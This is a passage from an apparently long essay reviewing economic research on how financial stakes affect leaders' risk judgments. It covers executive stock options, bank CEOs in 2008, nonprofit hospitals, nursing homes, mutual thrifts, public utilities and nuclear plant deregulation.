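Divesting still helps a great deal in this example, but mostly by changing how much risk the leader will accept. It corrects only about a third of the error in the estimate, because the leader's reputation, career and conscience are still at stake. In the last row, leaders care more about the victims and so have more reason to hope that there will be none. Their extra wishful thinking slightly more than cancels their extra caution. The value of ψ is invented, and Mayraz tested the formula on price charts, not on disasters, so the table shows only what the theory would imply.

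Two of Mayraz's other findings are relevant to rare dangers. The gap between farmers and bakers was £635 on charts that students found hard to predict and £269 on easier ones, so wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was weaker. More confident students also seemed more biased, with a gap of £628 compared with £276 for less confident students, though this comparison is statistically weak.

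Other research gives clearer evidence that a stake affects people's choices than that it affects their beliefs. According to Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, earlier studies gave only weak and controversial evidence that people overestimate the chance of outcomes they want, but strong evidence that they bet more heavily on them. In Seybert's two experiments, traders in laboratory markets took others' heavy bets as a sign of good information and became too optimistic themselves. In the same way, a founder who invests heavily in a project could make a colleague with no stake in it too optimistic.

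### Disclosing the stake

A less demanding remedy than divestment is to let people keep their stakes but disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. It is meant to help listeners discount biased advice by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and had advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, others when it was high. Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure also made the advisers exaggerate more, partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because a fair warning seemed to excuse them. Cain,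 Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

Other laboratory studies are more favourable to disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the damage. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection has some force for technical risk, where a biased expert is often sincere and listeners have no obvious lie to discount. Disclosure may help outsiders judge a leader's estimate, but it does not correct the beliefs of someone who sincerely underestimates a danger.

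### Deciding for other people

Trustees and salaried officials often decide about gains and losses that fall on someone else. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) studied such choices in a large experiment with real payments and a random sample of the Danish population. Participants chose the same for others as for themselves when nobody could lose money, but those who chose for others took more risk when losses were possible.

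Their explanation is that loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, comes from emotion, which weakens when the loss is someone else's. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, although it gains $25 on average. Someone deciding for a stranger may calmly accept it, and may be right to. That calm is less desirable when the worst outcome is a disaster that later wins can't repair. The stranger in these experiments would also receive any winnings, whereas people living near a chemical works bear the danger and get little of the profit.

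Meta-analyses have found little or no average difference between the risks people take for themselves and those they take for others. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found at most a very small one.

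The averages hide differences between settings. People tend to take more risk for others than for themselves in social decisions, and less in medical ones. With money, they tend to take less risk for others when the choice involves gains and more when it involves losses, though not every experiment finds this pattern. *Self-other differences in decision making under risk* (2018) reports more caution for others over gains but no difference over losses, and *Risk taking on behalf of others* (2020) reports a slight tendency to take less risk with other people's money.

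The 2018 experiments suggest that the caution comes from a sense of responsibility. The caution disappeared when both options were uncertain, so neither was obviously safe. A doctor who recommends a risky operation can expect to be held responsible if the patient dies, but an official whose decision slightly increases a danger twenty years away may never be. That official would then have neither a personal loss nor much sense of responsibility to encourage care.

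### Effort and accuracy

Jensen and Meckling expected managers with smaller stakes to make less effort. A bonus for accuracy might seem to solve this problem because, unlike shares, it pays managers for a correct answer even when that answer is bad news.

The experiments on bias give little reason to think that accuracy bonuses would correct the estimate. Landeo notes that evidence on payment size in general is inconclusive and seems to depend on the task, citing, among other work, a 1999 review of 74 experiments by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth. In that review, higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, and it helped mainly with judgments that improve with effort. More recently, Schaak and colleagues asked students, farm advisers and other experts to predict how much risk farmers would accept. Neither a prize for the best prediction nor payments for accuracy significantly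 improved their predictions.

People who put more effort into checking for danger often find more of it. An inspector who reads all 400 pages of a maintenance log will find faults that a colleague who reads only the summary will miss. But if the first inspector is an owner, he may interpret a fault optimistically when a colleague with no stake would have taken it seriously if she had found it.

In Mayraz's model, when beliefs follow a bell curve, the bias grows in proportion to the stake multiplied by the square of the uncertainty. An owner with twice the stake who halves the uncertainty by careful study therefore ends up with half the bias. But this requires uncertainty that study can reduce, such as whether a brake is worn, which more inspections can settle. Where informed experts still disagree after years of study, as Mayraz says they commonly do about war, politics and financial markets,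 even an owner who spends heavily on information will have plenty of room for wishful thinking.

### From a few pounds to billions

Participants in these experiments stood to gain or lose no more than pocket money or part of a grade. Large stakes could increase the bias, because people have more to hope for, or reduce it, because they can afford good advice. When Mayraz halved the stake, the gap fell from £495 to £260. That is about what the model predicts, but the sample was too small to rule out no change.

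We also can't assume that the bias grows in proportion to the stake. If farmers and bakers were equally biased, each group's predictions shifted by about £226. If that shift grew in proportion to the stake, a stake sixty times larger, worth at most £720, would shift predictions by more than the whole range of possible prices. The bias must level off at some point, but these experiments cannot show at what stake.

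The participants' inexperience is a smaller worry than the sums at stake. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of self-serving bias among experienced trial lawyers and professional negotiators of schoolteachers' contracts. They also point out that disputants would have to lose many trials before they blamed their own judgment instead of unfair judges. People who judge the risk of a catastrophe get even less feedback.

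Records of real decisions, such as votes by drug advisers with industry ties, involve far more money than laboratory experiments do, but the advisers' ties were not assigned at random. The experiments are therefore better evidence that taking a side can bias a sincere estimate than of how much a billion-dollar shareholding would bias one.

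## Do executives with more shares and options take more risk?

The chief executive of a large American company often holds shares and options worth many times a year's pay, and the company has to disclose them. Researchers can therefore study much larger stakes than they could offer in a laboratory. They usually measure risk by the volatility of the company's shares (how widely the price swings over a year) or by decisions that affect volatility, such as how much the company borrows.

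Two measures, delta and vega, help separate the effects of shares from those of options. Delta is how much an executive's wealth changes when the share price moves by 1%, and vega is how much it changes when volatility rises by one percentage point. A share in an ordinary company has delta but almost no vega, because its owner gains as much from a rise in the price as they lose from an equal fall. An option has both. More vega should encourage risk-taking, but more delta may discourage it, so we can't tell from theory alone whether options lead executives to take more risk.

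### Stock options

In *Managerial incentives and risk-taking* (2006), Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that companies whose chief executives had higher vega spent relatively more on research and less on plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more. The influence also ran the other way, as companies with riskier policies tended to give their chiefs more vega and less delta. The estimates adjust for this, but the adjustment is only as reliable as the researchers' model of why boards grant options.

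In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) looked instead for increases in option pay whose timing was unrelated to a company's plans. Many boards set option pay for about two years at a time. Under one common type of plan, the CEO receives options of the same dollar value each year of a cycle and usually gets a raise when a new cycle begins. Shue and Townsend used the length of each CEO's last cycle to predict when the next would start. For example, a CEO whose cycles began in 1990 and 1992 would be due for another in 1994. Using the predicted date guards against the possibility that a board moved the raise forward because it wanted more risk.

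The value of new options grew by about 15% more in these predicted years than in others, and volatility also jumped. The estimate implies that a 10% increase in new options raises volatility by about 3.8%, such as from 29% a year to 30%. Risk did not change significantly in predicted years when option pay failed to rise, which makes it less likely that some other two-year cycle caused the jump in volatility.

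A second test compared these chief executives with others who received a fixed number of options each year. When share prices across an industry rise, a fixed number of new options becomes more valuable, while a fixed dollar amount does not. The estimated increase in volatility was 2.8% to 4.2%, close to the first result despite different assumptions.

Borrowing accounted for nearly half of the extra volatility, and the effects on investment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. More borrowing makes a manufacturer riskier for its investors and lenders, but it doesn't make accidents at its plants more likely. Heavy borrowing by banks, however, endangers the public. The effect of options appeared to be about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but the samples were too small to establish the difference.

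Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) reached a different conclusion in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, which studied a change in American accounting rules. Until late 2005, companies could usually grant options without reporting any expense. Once they had to report the options' full value as an expense, options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Vega also fell significantly, but Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that companies then took less risk. The companies facing the largest new accounting charges cut options most, so many boards had probably granted options because they looked free, with little thought about risk.

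Shue and Townsend give two reasons to doubt that this episode shows options are harmless. First, companies replaced many of the options with shares, often ones that paid out only if performance passed a threshold. Such shares reward risk in much the same way as options. Second, the new rule applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

Later studies of the same rule avoided the second problem. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* compared oil and gas companies that had paid their chief executives in options with others that had not, or that had already chosen to report options as an expense. After the change, the first group greatly increased its hedging, which protects a company against swings in oil and gas prices. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* also found that managers became more cautious when a company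 cut their options without adding another incentive or check in their place.

The literature is still divided. The last of these papers cites studies in which managers with more options lowered volatility or held more cash, and others in which options made no difference. Shue and Townsend's finding deserves the most weight because two separate sources of timing gave similar results. But it concerns the effect of adding options to a pay package that usually contained plenty already. The effect was three to five times larger where the new grant was large compared with the options the chief executive already held.

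Options may also affect the quality of the risks executives take. In *Swinging for the fences*, CEOs with many options delivered more big losses than big gains. If they had only made larger bets of the same quality, they should have produced roughly equal numbers of each. But boards had not assigned these options at random, and struggling companies may grant more of them, which could also explain the losses.

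### Bank chiefs in 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, many commentators blamed bankers' pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this idea on 95 American banks. They recorded each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006 and followed the bank's performance to the end of 2008. If poor alignment with shareholders caused the crisis, banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have done best.

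Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did no better and may have done worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how many dollars the executive would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower, after controlling for the bank's size and other characteristics. The percentage of the bank that the executive owned had no reliable relation to returns. Larger cash bonuses and higher option vega (the gain in the options' value when the share price becomes more volatile) were not associated with worse performance either.

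The CEOs themselves lost heavily. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held shares and options worth $1,062 million at the end of 2006, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million. The average CEO in the sample lost about $31 million on shares alone, though the median loss was about $5 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no trades that would have hedged their losses. They infer that the CEOs took risks they believed would benefit shareholders and were surprised by the outcome.

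Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that losses at the end do not show how executives fared over the whole period. They examined the top five executives at both Bear Stearns and Lehman from 2000 to 2008. According to *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009), a summary of their figures, these ten people received $491 million in cash bonuses and sold $1,966 million of shares, or about $246 million each in total. In a newspaper article, Bebchuk and colleagues wrote that the executives were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by," their leadership. This shows that the executives ended the decade rich, but not that they expected the collapse.

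Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, extended the calculation to chief executives at 14 of the largest financial institutions. They added the executives' salaries and bonuses to their net sales of shares, then compared the total with what the executives lost on their holdings in 2008.

| Period | Net share sales | Salary and bonuses | Loss on shares in 2008 | Overall result |
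|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | $1,771m | $891m | $2,013m | +$649m |
| 2002–2008 | $1,398m | $667m | $2,013m | +$52m |
| 2004–2008 | $1,132m | $469m | $2,013m | −$412m |

Whether the total is positive or negative depends on the starting year. Bhagat and Bolton prefer the longest period because lending to risky borrowers grew rapidly from about 2000. They also point out that Lehman alone accounts for the negative total in the last row.

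They illustrate the bad incentive with a trading strategy that earns $500 million in five years out of six and loses $5 billion in the sixth. On average it loses about $417 million a year. If investors think the bad year would cost only $1 billion, they will expect an average gain of $250 million a year and bid up the shares. A chief executive who knows the real size of the loss can sell shares at the inflated price for several years before it happens.

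Chief executives who were honest but mistaken could still have made money over the period as a whole, although Bhagat and Bolton argue that they would have lost it along with their long-term shareholders. An honest executive also draws a salary for nine years, and one paid largely in shares has good reason to sell some and diversify, as Bhagat and Bolton acknowledge. At the 14 institutions, chief executives' median net sales over the period were 59.7% of what they had held in 2000, compared with 4.0% at 37 lenders that received no money from the government's rescue programme. But Bhagat and Bolton chose the 14 for their part in the crisis, and those institutions were far larger than the 37, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the executives sold because they knew of a danger.

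Large losses are equally poor evidence that an executive didn't know about a risk. Suppose a chief executive holds $300 million in shares and can take out an extra $60 million in every good year by following a risky policy. Each year, the policy has a 10% chance of wiping out the shares. The policy is profitable on average if that chance is below 60 ÷ (60 + 300), or about 17%, so a chief executive who cares only about money will knowingly accept the 10% risk. When the collapse comes, that executive will lose $300 million, the same as one with equal holdings who sincerely thought the policy was safe. Keeping the shares until the collapse isn't evidence of ignorance either, because an executive can know the odds without knowing when the collapse will come.

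*Paid to Fail* (2010), an article by Bebchuk and colleagues, presents errors of judgment and flawed incentives as alternatives, but they can occur together. Mayraz's farmers and bakers made sincere forecasts that were biased towards the prices that would earn them the most. A chief executive with $900 million dependent on the mortgage market has a similar reason to believe that house prices will hold up, and will keep the shares because he believes it. This would fit both the poor returns at banks whose chiefs had large stakes and the lack of selling, but it is a conjecture because nobody recorded the chiefs' private estimates at the time.

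Even perfect alignment between bank executives and shareholders may not protect anyone else, for the reasons Bebchuk gave the Senate subcommittee. American banks raise roughly 90% of their money by borrowing, so shareholders escape most of a very large loss and their shares behave somewhat like options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that their measure of vega, which counted only options, may therefore understate how much a bank chief gains from volatility. Their finding that better alignment failed to protect shareholders is even weaker evidence about whether it protected the public.

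In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) questioned whether pay had caused the risk. They argued that some financial firms are risky from the start, and that managers who dislike risk will hold a stake in one only if their total pay is higher. They tested this on American financial firms from 1992 to 2008, comparing firms of similar size and type. Firms paid their top executives more if their shares had moved more sharply with the stock market in the past or had been riskier in their first year of trading. Bear Stearns and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, were almost always in the best-paying fifth.

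The share of the firm that insiders owned had little relation to its risk. High pay was no more common at firms whose managers were well protected from shareholders, and large investment institutions owned larger stakes in the risky, high-paying firms. If these investors wanted the risk, a chief executive who gave up shares would still have faced pressure to take it, or been replaced by someone who would. However, a firm's early risk is an imperfect substitute for randomly assigned risk, because the firm may have had aggressive managers and generous pay from the beginning, with each reinforcing the other.

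### Managers sheltered from shareholders

In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. The laws applied to companies registered in the state, wherever they operated, so researchers could compare neighbouring companies in the same industry under different takeover laws. If shareholder pressure had been restraining reckless managers, those protected by the laws should have begun to take more risk.

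Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) found that managers sheltered from takeovers paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Their companies also became less productive and less profitable. These managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid trouble, including the work of expanding.

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, used the same laws and found that managers also worked to make their companies safer. Volatility fell by about 5%, and cash holdings rose by 13%. Companies made 27% more acquisitions, two-thirds of the extra ones in new industries, and their share prices fell by 1.2% on average around the announcements. Laziness cannot explain the acquisitions, because buying a company takes effort. The managers behaved much as Amihud and Lev had predicted, and those who bought more companies were less likely to lose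 their jobs over the next ten years.

The increase in diversifying acquisitions occurred only where managers owned more of the company than was typical. It was strongest among chief executives under 55, who had more of their careers ahead of them, and it did not occur at companies with little debt, where failure was unlikely. Profits tended to fall relative to assets at companies where managers owned little or debt was low, as we would expect if those managers had relaxed. In ordinary companies, then, a large shareholding seems to give sheltered managers a reason to guard against failure, while those who own little have more room to relax.

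Gormley and Matsa's findings held when they accounted for other state laws and court rulings on takeovers, and for the companies that had lobbied for protection. A bigger obstacle to applying the findings to leaders with no financial stake is that the laws made managers harder to dismiss, which weakens career concerns, but didn't reduce their shareholdings. A chief executive who gives up shares but can still lose the job may remain under plenty of pressure to take risks.

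### Whose risk falls when a stake goes?

A manager can protect the company without protecting the people it endangers. In their earlier paper *Growing out of trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa studied companies whose workers had been exposed to substances newly found to cause cancer. Many of these companies, especially the financially weak ones, responded to the risk of lawsuits by buying large, unrelated businesses that produced plenty of cash. The purchases reduced shareholder value on average, and they appear to have served mainly to reduce managers' own exposure to the company's risk.

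Such a purchase may leave more money to compensate sick workers, which would ease the problem Shavell described of companies too poor to pay for the harm they do. By the usual measures, the manager has become more cautious, even though the purchase does not remove the substance from the air.

Volatility is a particularly poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, because a company's shares may barely move until one happens. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about financial firms that sell protection against a market crash, and this is one reason they also measured how closely each firm's shares followed the market. This second measure helps with financial crashes, but not with a laboratory whose worst accident would have little to do with the stock market.

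These studies also include few, if any, executives without a stake. The median bank chief in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample held $35.6 million in shares and options, and the typical chief's holdings were worth about eight times annual pay. Comparing someone who holds $35 million with someone who holds $100 million tells us little about someone who holds none, whose decisions would depend much more on salary, reputation and the job's other benefits.

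If a company wants its chief executive to take fewer financial risks, the evidence supports removing options before shares. Options can become more valuable when the share price is more volatile, and where researchers could isolate their effect most clearly, more options led to more risk. Ordinary shares can make a manager more careful, particularly when the company could fail, and removing them would take away that reason for care along with the hope of profit. In a heavily indebted bank, shares may also encourage gambling, so the case for removing them is stronger there. This evidence gives no reason to expect that a chief executive without shares or options would take more care over damage the company will never have to pay for.

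## Are nonprofit chiefs and others without owners to enrich more careful?

Almost every executive in the studies of pay owned shares, but leaders of organisations without private shareholders own none. The chiefs of nonprofit hospitals, depositor-owned savings banks and city water utilities cannot get rich from a rise in the organisation's value. Private firms often do the same work under much the same rules, so researchers can compare the two by counting deaths and violations instead of relying on share prices.

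### The non-distribution constraint

A nonprofit may make a profit, but it may not pay that profit to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the non-distribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), and argued that it makes nonprofits easier to trust when buyers cannot judge what they are getting. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed a family abroad will not see whether the food arrives. The owner of a for-profit business could keep the money without the donor finding out, but a charity's managers have less reason to cheat because they cannot keep the surplus.

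Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this argument into a model. A founder sells a service at an agreed price and then chooses its quality, which no court can check. Higher quality costs money, but poor quality damages his reputation or troubles his conscience. The founder of an ordinary firm keeps whatever he saves by cutting quality, whereas the founder of a nonprofit can take the savings only as perks, such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less to him than the same amount in cash.

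Suppose that supplying quality *q* costs $*q*²/2, so that each further unit costs about $*q*, and that the founder values the harm to his reputation or conscience from each unit of missing quality at $2. The owner of an ordinary firm will raise quality to 2, because beyond that another unit would cost more than it is worth to him. A nonprofit founder who values a dollar of perquisites at 50 cents gives up only half as much when he spends a dollar on quality, so he raises quality to 4. Customers who expect this will pay more, so even a selfish founder may do better by giving up the right to the profits.

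In this example, a founder with no conscience and no reputation to lose does best by choosing zero quality under either form. The constraint only weakens the incentive to cut corners, so the founder needs some other reason not to. Glaeser and Shleifer add that the promise is credible only if founders cannot later convert the nonprofit into an ordinary firm and collect the profits. They also predict that nonprofit status will lose its appeal as potential profits grow, which is relevant to OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit.

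The model is about customers, employees and donors, who can reward a founder for making the promise. People who live near a dangerous plant cannot reward the founder, but the constraint could still protect them once it is in place, because managers would gain less by saving money on safety.

Recent critics doubt that the theory explains which organisations become nonprofits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) points out that applicants can now learn a great deal about universities from rankings, while dental practices are mostly run for profit even though patients can rarely judge the work. It suggests that a sense of purpose may better explain why founders choose the nonprofit form and why it succeeds.

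*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy, and argues that it is a mistake to compare only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. A manager's choice also depends on what they could lose, which may be more for a manager with a large shareholding.

### What nonprofit hospitals reward

Nonprofit chiefs own no shares, but their pay can still depend on profit. In *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, Brickley and Van Horn (2002) found that chief executives in a large sample of American nonprofit hospitals earned more, and were less likely to leave, when the hospital had a higher return on its assets. They found no evidence of explicit rewards for altruistic work. Chief executives' departures also appeared to be more closely tied to financial results than at for-profit hospitals.

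Other studies differ on how closely executives' pay is linked to profit. *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals* covered about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996 and found that, on average, top executives' pay was only very weakly linked to profitability. The link grew stronger where health maintenance organisations, a type of insurer that put hospitals under financial pressure, became more common. Top executives also left more often in those places, mainly at the less profitable hospitals.

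In the most recent study, *Control Without Ownership* (2025), Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios followed about 2,000 nonprofit hospitals from 2000 to 2018. A ten-percentage-point rise in a hospital's profit margin was associated with nearly 6% higher pay for its chief executive the following year. Pay had no relation to the quality of care or the amount of charity care, and the results for chief executives' departures were similar. Unlike Brickley and Van Horn, they found that chief executives' jobs depended less on performance at nonprofit hospitals than at profit-making ones.

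A nonprofit hospital chief is therefore only partly disinterested. Pay that rises with the profit margin is a much smaller stake than a large shareholding and is unlikely to make anyone rich, but it rewards the same savings, such as employing fewer nurses.

Outside pressure on these chiefs is also weak. Nonprofit hospitals with poor finances were half as likely to be taken over as similar for-profit ones, and poor care did not make nonprofits more likely to be taken over. Nonprofit boards have little financial reason to intervene. Among large hospital groups, the median outside director of a for-profit group received about $270,000 a year and held $594,000 of its shares, while nonprofit directors typically received nothing. Unaffiliated nonprofit directors were also less likely to have worked in hospitals (25%, compared with 47% at the for-profit groups).

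Yet the nonprofits gave better care on average. Lewellen and colleagues combined death rates, readmissions and patients' opinions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, into an index on which nonprofits scored 0.08 and profit-making hospitals −0.29. The death and readmission rates are adjusted for how ill the patients were, but the two kinds of hospital may differ in other ways. Quality also declined at nonprofits that became profit-making. This supports Hansmann's theory better than a simple comparison does, although hospitals that convert may already be in trouble.

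If nobody pays the chiefs for good care, good care must have another source. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) argues that organisations without owners tend to fall under the control of their elite workers, who in a hospital are the doctors. Doctors who want good equipment and their colleagues' respect may protect patients as a result, but they may also protect a dangerous colleague. Glaeser thinks these organisations still do their basic work reasonably well, probably because they have to compete.

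A board that relies on its chief for information may also see the organisation differently from the chief. Bernstein, Buse and Bilimoria, in *Revisiting Agency and Stewardship Theories*, surveyed chief executives and board chairs at 474 nonprofits and found that they differed significantly in how they saw the board's performance, leadership, meetings and diversity. Their claim that this supports agency theory goes too far, because two people with identical aims can disagree about whether a meeting went well. But the finding is evidence against assuming that leaders who share a mission will see a problem the same way.

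### Nursing homes

Nursing homes are close to Hansmann's ideal case because many residents are too ill or confused to judge their care, and relatives see only part of it. Glaeser and Shleifer cite earlier evidence that for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep residents calm. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) describes ample research finding worse care in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones. But families choose homes, and a home with frailer or poorer residents may have worse results however well it treats them.

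Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, dealt with much of this problem by studying nursing homes that were sold to new owners. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Between 2000 and 2017, these firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues tracked 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

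In a before-and-after comparison, the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by about 2% of its average level. This understated the harm, because the homes began to take healthier patients after the purchase. Most patients go to a home nearby, so Gupta and colleagues compared similar patients who lived at different distances from a home owned by a private equity firm. In this comparison, going to such a home raised the death rate by 11%.

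Changes in staffing are a likely cause of the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who wash residents and help them move about, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment, and appear to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were concentrated among lower-risk patients. Quality fell most in homes that relied heavily on Medicare, where income depended least on satisfying customers.

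Every home in this study already had owners who could take the profits, so the study measures the effect of a stronger and more urgent profit motive and provides no direct evidence about nonprofits. The buyers also chose which homes to buy, although death rates in those homes had not been rising beforehand. Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence for the mechanism in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, because owners who stood to gain more from savings made cuts that patients could not easily detect, and more patients died.

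### Savings banks without shareholders

Thrifts in the United States are lenders that take savings and specialise in home loans. Some have shareholders, while others, called mutuals, have depositors but no shareholders. Both kinds face the same regulations, and government insurance protects their depositors, so neither has to pay savers much more interest when it takes risks.

As at other banks, shareholders have a reason to gamble because the insurer bears any losses beyond their own investment. A mutual's manager on a fixed salary gains nothing if a risky loan succeeds and may lose the job if it fails.

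*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) compared 743 mutuals with about 400 thrifts that had shareholders. Between 2007 and 2013, the failure rate was 2.3% for the mutuals and 11.5% for the others. Mutuals were still less likely to fail after adjustments for the thrifts' finances and for local unemployment and house prices. For a thrift with average characteristics, having shareholders would have added about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of failure.

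Those adjustments may hide part of ownership's effect. Lending to builders and land developers was the only kind that predicted failure, and thrifts with shareholders had expanded it faster during the boom. Ownership probably mattered most in the decision to make those loans, and comparing only thrifts with equal amounts of them leaves that decision out.

Similar differences appeared during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many thrifts failed. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits varied more from year to year at thrifts with shareholders, and that mutuals bought riskier assets after converting to share ownership. In a companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed two thrifts that had been alike before 1983. One converted, and only then adopted a riskier strategy.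 It paid large sums to its controlling shareholders before it eventually failed.

The change within the same thrift makes it hard to argue that cautious people simply prefer to run mutuals, though managers who want to take more risk may be the ones who seek a conversion. Mutuals also have difficulty raising outside money, so they tend to keep larger reserves, which make failure less likely whatever the manager's motives.

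A mutual's manager can be careful out of self-interest. Balla and colleagues explain that depositors rarely vote, that nobody can buy enough shares to take control, and that managers are unlikely to lose their jobs unless the thrift is close to failing. Managers therefore do best to avoid anything that could end a comfortable job. High salaries and inefficiency are expected to result, although studies that Jahera (2006) reviews disagree about whether mutuals really spend more for their managers' benefit. The managers' caution protects the deposit insurer because they lose their jobs in the same failures that cost the insurer money. They would not take the same care to prevent a pollution leak that never threatened the organisation.

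### Publicly owned plants

Many power plants, hospitals and water systems belong to governments, whose officials cannot keep any money they save by polluting. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private facilities, including more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act and more than 4,200 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance and 20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations. If the wish to enrich owners were the main reason for breaking environmental rules, the public plants and hospitals should have had better records than the private ones.

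Regulators were also less likely to fine or otherwise sanction publicly owned facilities than private ones for a violation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Konisky warned against drawing simple conclusions from the study, and public and private plants may differ in age, budget or the people they serve.

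Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is political. Public agencies face different compliance costs from private firms and have more reason to fight a rule through political channels. The usual penalties may also affect them less. A fine on a private firm reduces its owner's wealth, so the owner has a reason to press the manager to obey. When a regulator fines a city's water department, taxpayers or customers pay, and the department's head still earns the same salary.

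Removing the financial stake therefore makes fines and lawsuits much less effective against an organisation, because they work by threatening people's money. Arguments for disinterest tend to leave this out. A city that wants its managers to fear a violation needs to threaten something else, such as their jobs.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

Starting in the late 1990s, several American states opened their electricity markets to competition. About half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

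Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. Several measures of safety improved after the sales and the end of price controls, and the reactors produced more electricity. In a summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman claims more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Managers in a competitive market want to avoid incidents because a reactor that has to shut down earns nothing until it restarts.

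The improvement may be much smaller than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems in the data on initiating events, the mishaps that could lead to an accident. After the corrections, the estimated effect was considerably smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when the data for 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Both papers suggest that the feared decline in safety did not occur, but we should be wary of crediting the profit motive with making reactors safer.

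Many of the utilities that sold the reactors had shareholders, so this study, like the nursing home study, compares weaker and stronger profit motives. But the results are very different. Profit encourages care when carelessness quickly becomes expensive for the firm. Poor maintenance at a reactor can soon cause a shutdown that costs the owner a great deal. In the nursing homes, cutting nursing assistants' hours saved money and few customers noticed.

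That protection does not extend to the worst accidents. An owner has good reason to prevent a faulty pump from stopping production for a month. But Shavell's argument about limited assets still applies to a meltdown that would cost many times what the company is worth, and we can't tell from counts of small mishaps whether the new owners spend enough to prevent one.

### When should the lack of owners help?

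Evidence from these industries suggests that the lack of owners helps most when cutting corners is profitable, customers can't easily see the harm, and the people in charge would suffer in some other way if it happened. Nursing homes meet the first two conditions, and doctors' or nurses' professional pride may supply the third. In thrifts, the insurer bears much of the loss from a gamble, and fear of unemployment restrains managers as conscience does elsewhere. The public plants seem not to have met the third condition, since their managers suffered little from violations, whether through fines or otherwise.

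By this reasoning, nonprofits should be well suited to supplying blood for transfusions. Patients cannot tell whether a unit of blood is infected, every test costs money, and the people who run blood banks care about their reputation for saving lives. The arrival of AIDS in the early 1980s severely tested how careful these blood banks were.

### Blood banks and plasma companies in 1983

At that time, the Red Cross and other nonprofits collected most of the blood used for transfusions in America, and their donors were unpaid volunteers. Commercial companies paid people for plasma, the liquid part of blood, and used it to make clotting factor for people with haemophilia. They pooled plasma from thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch.

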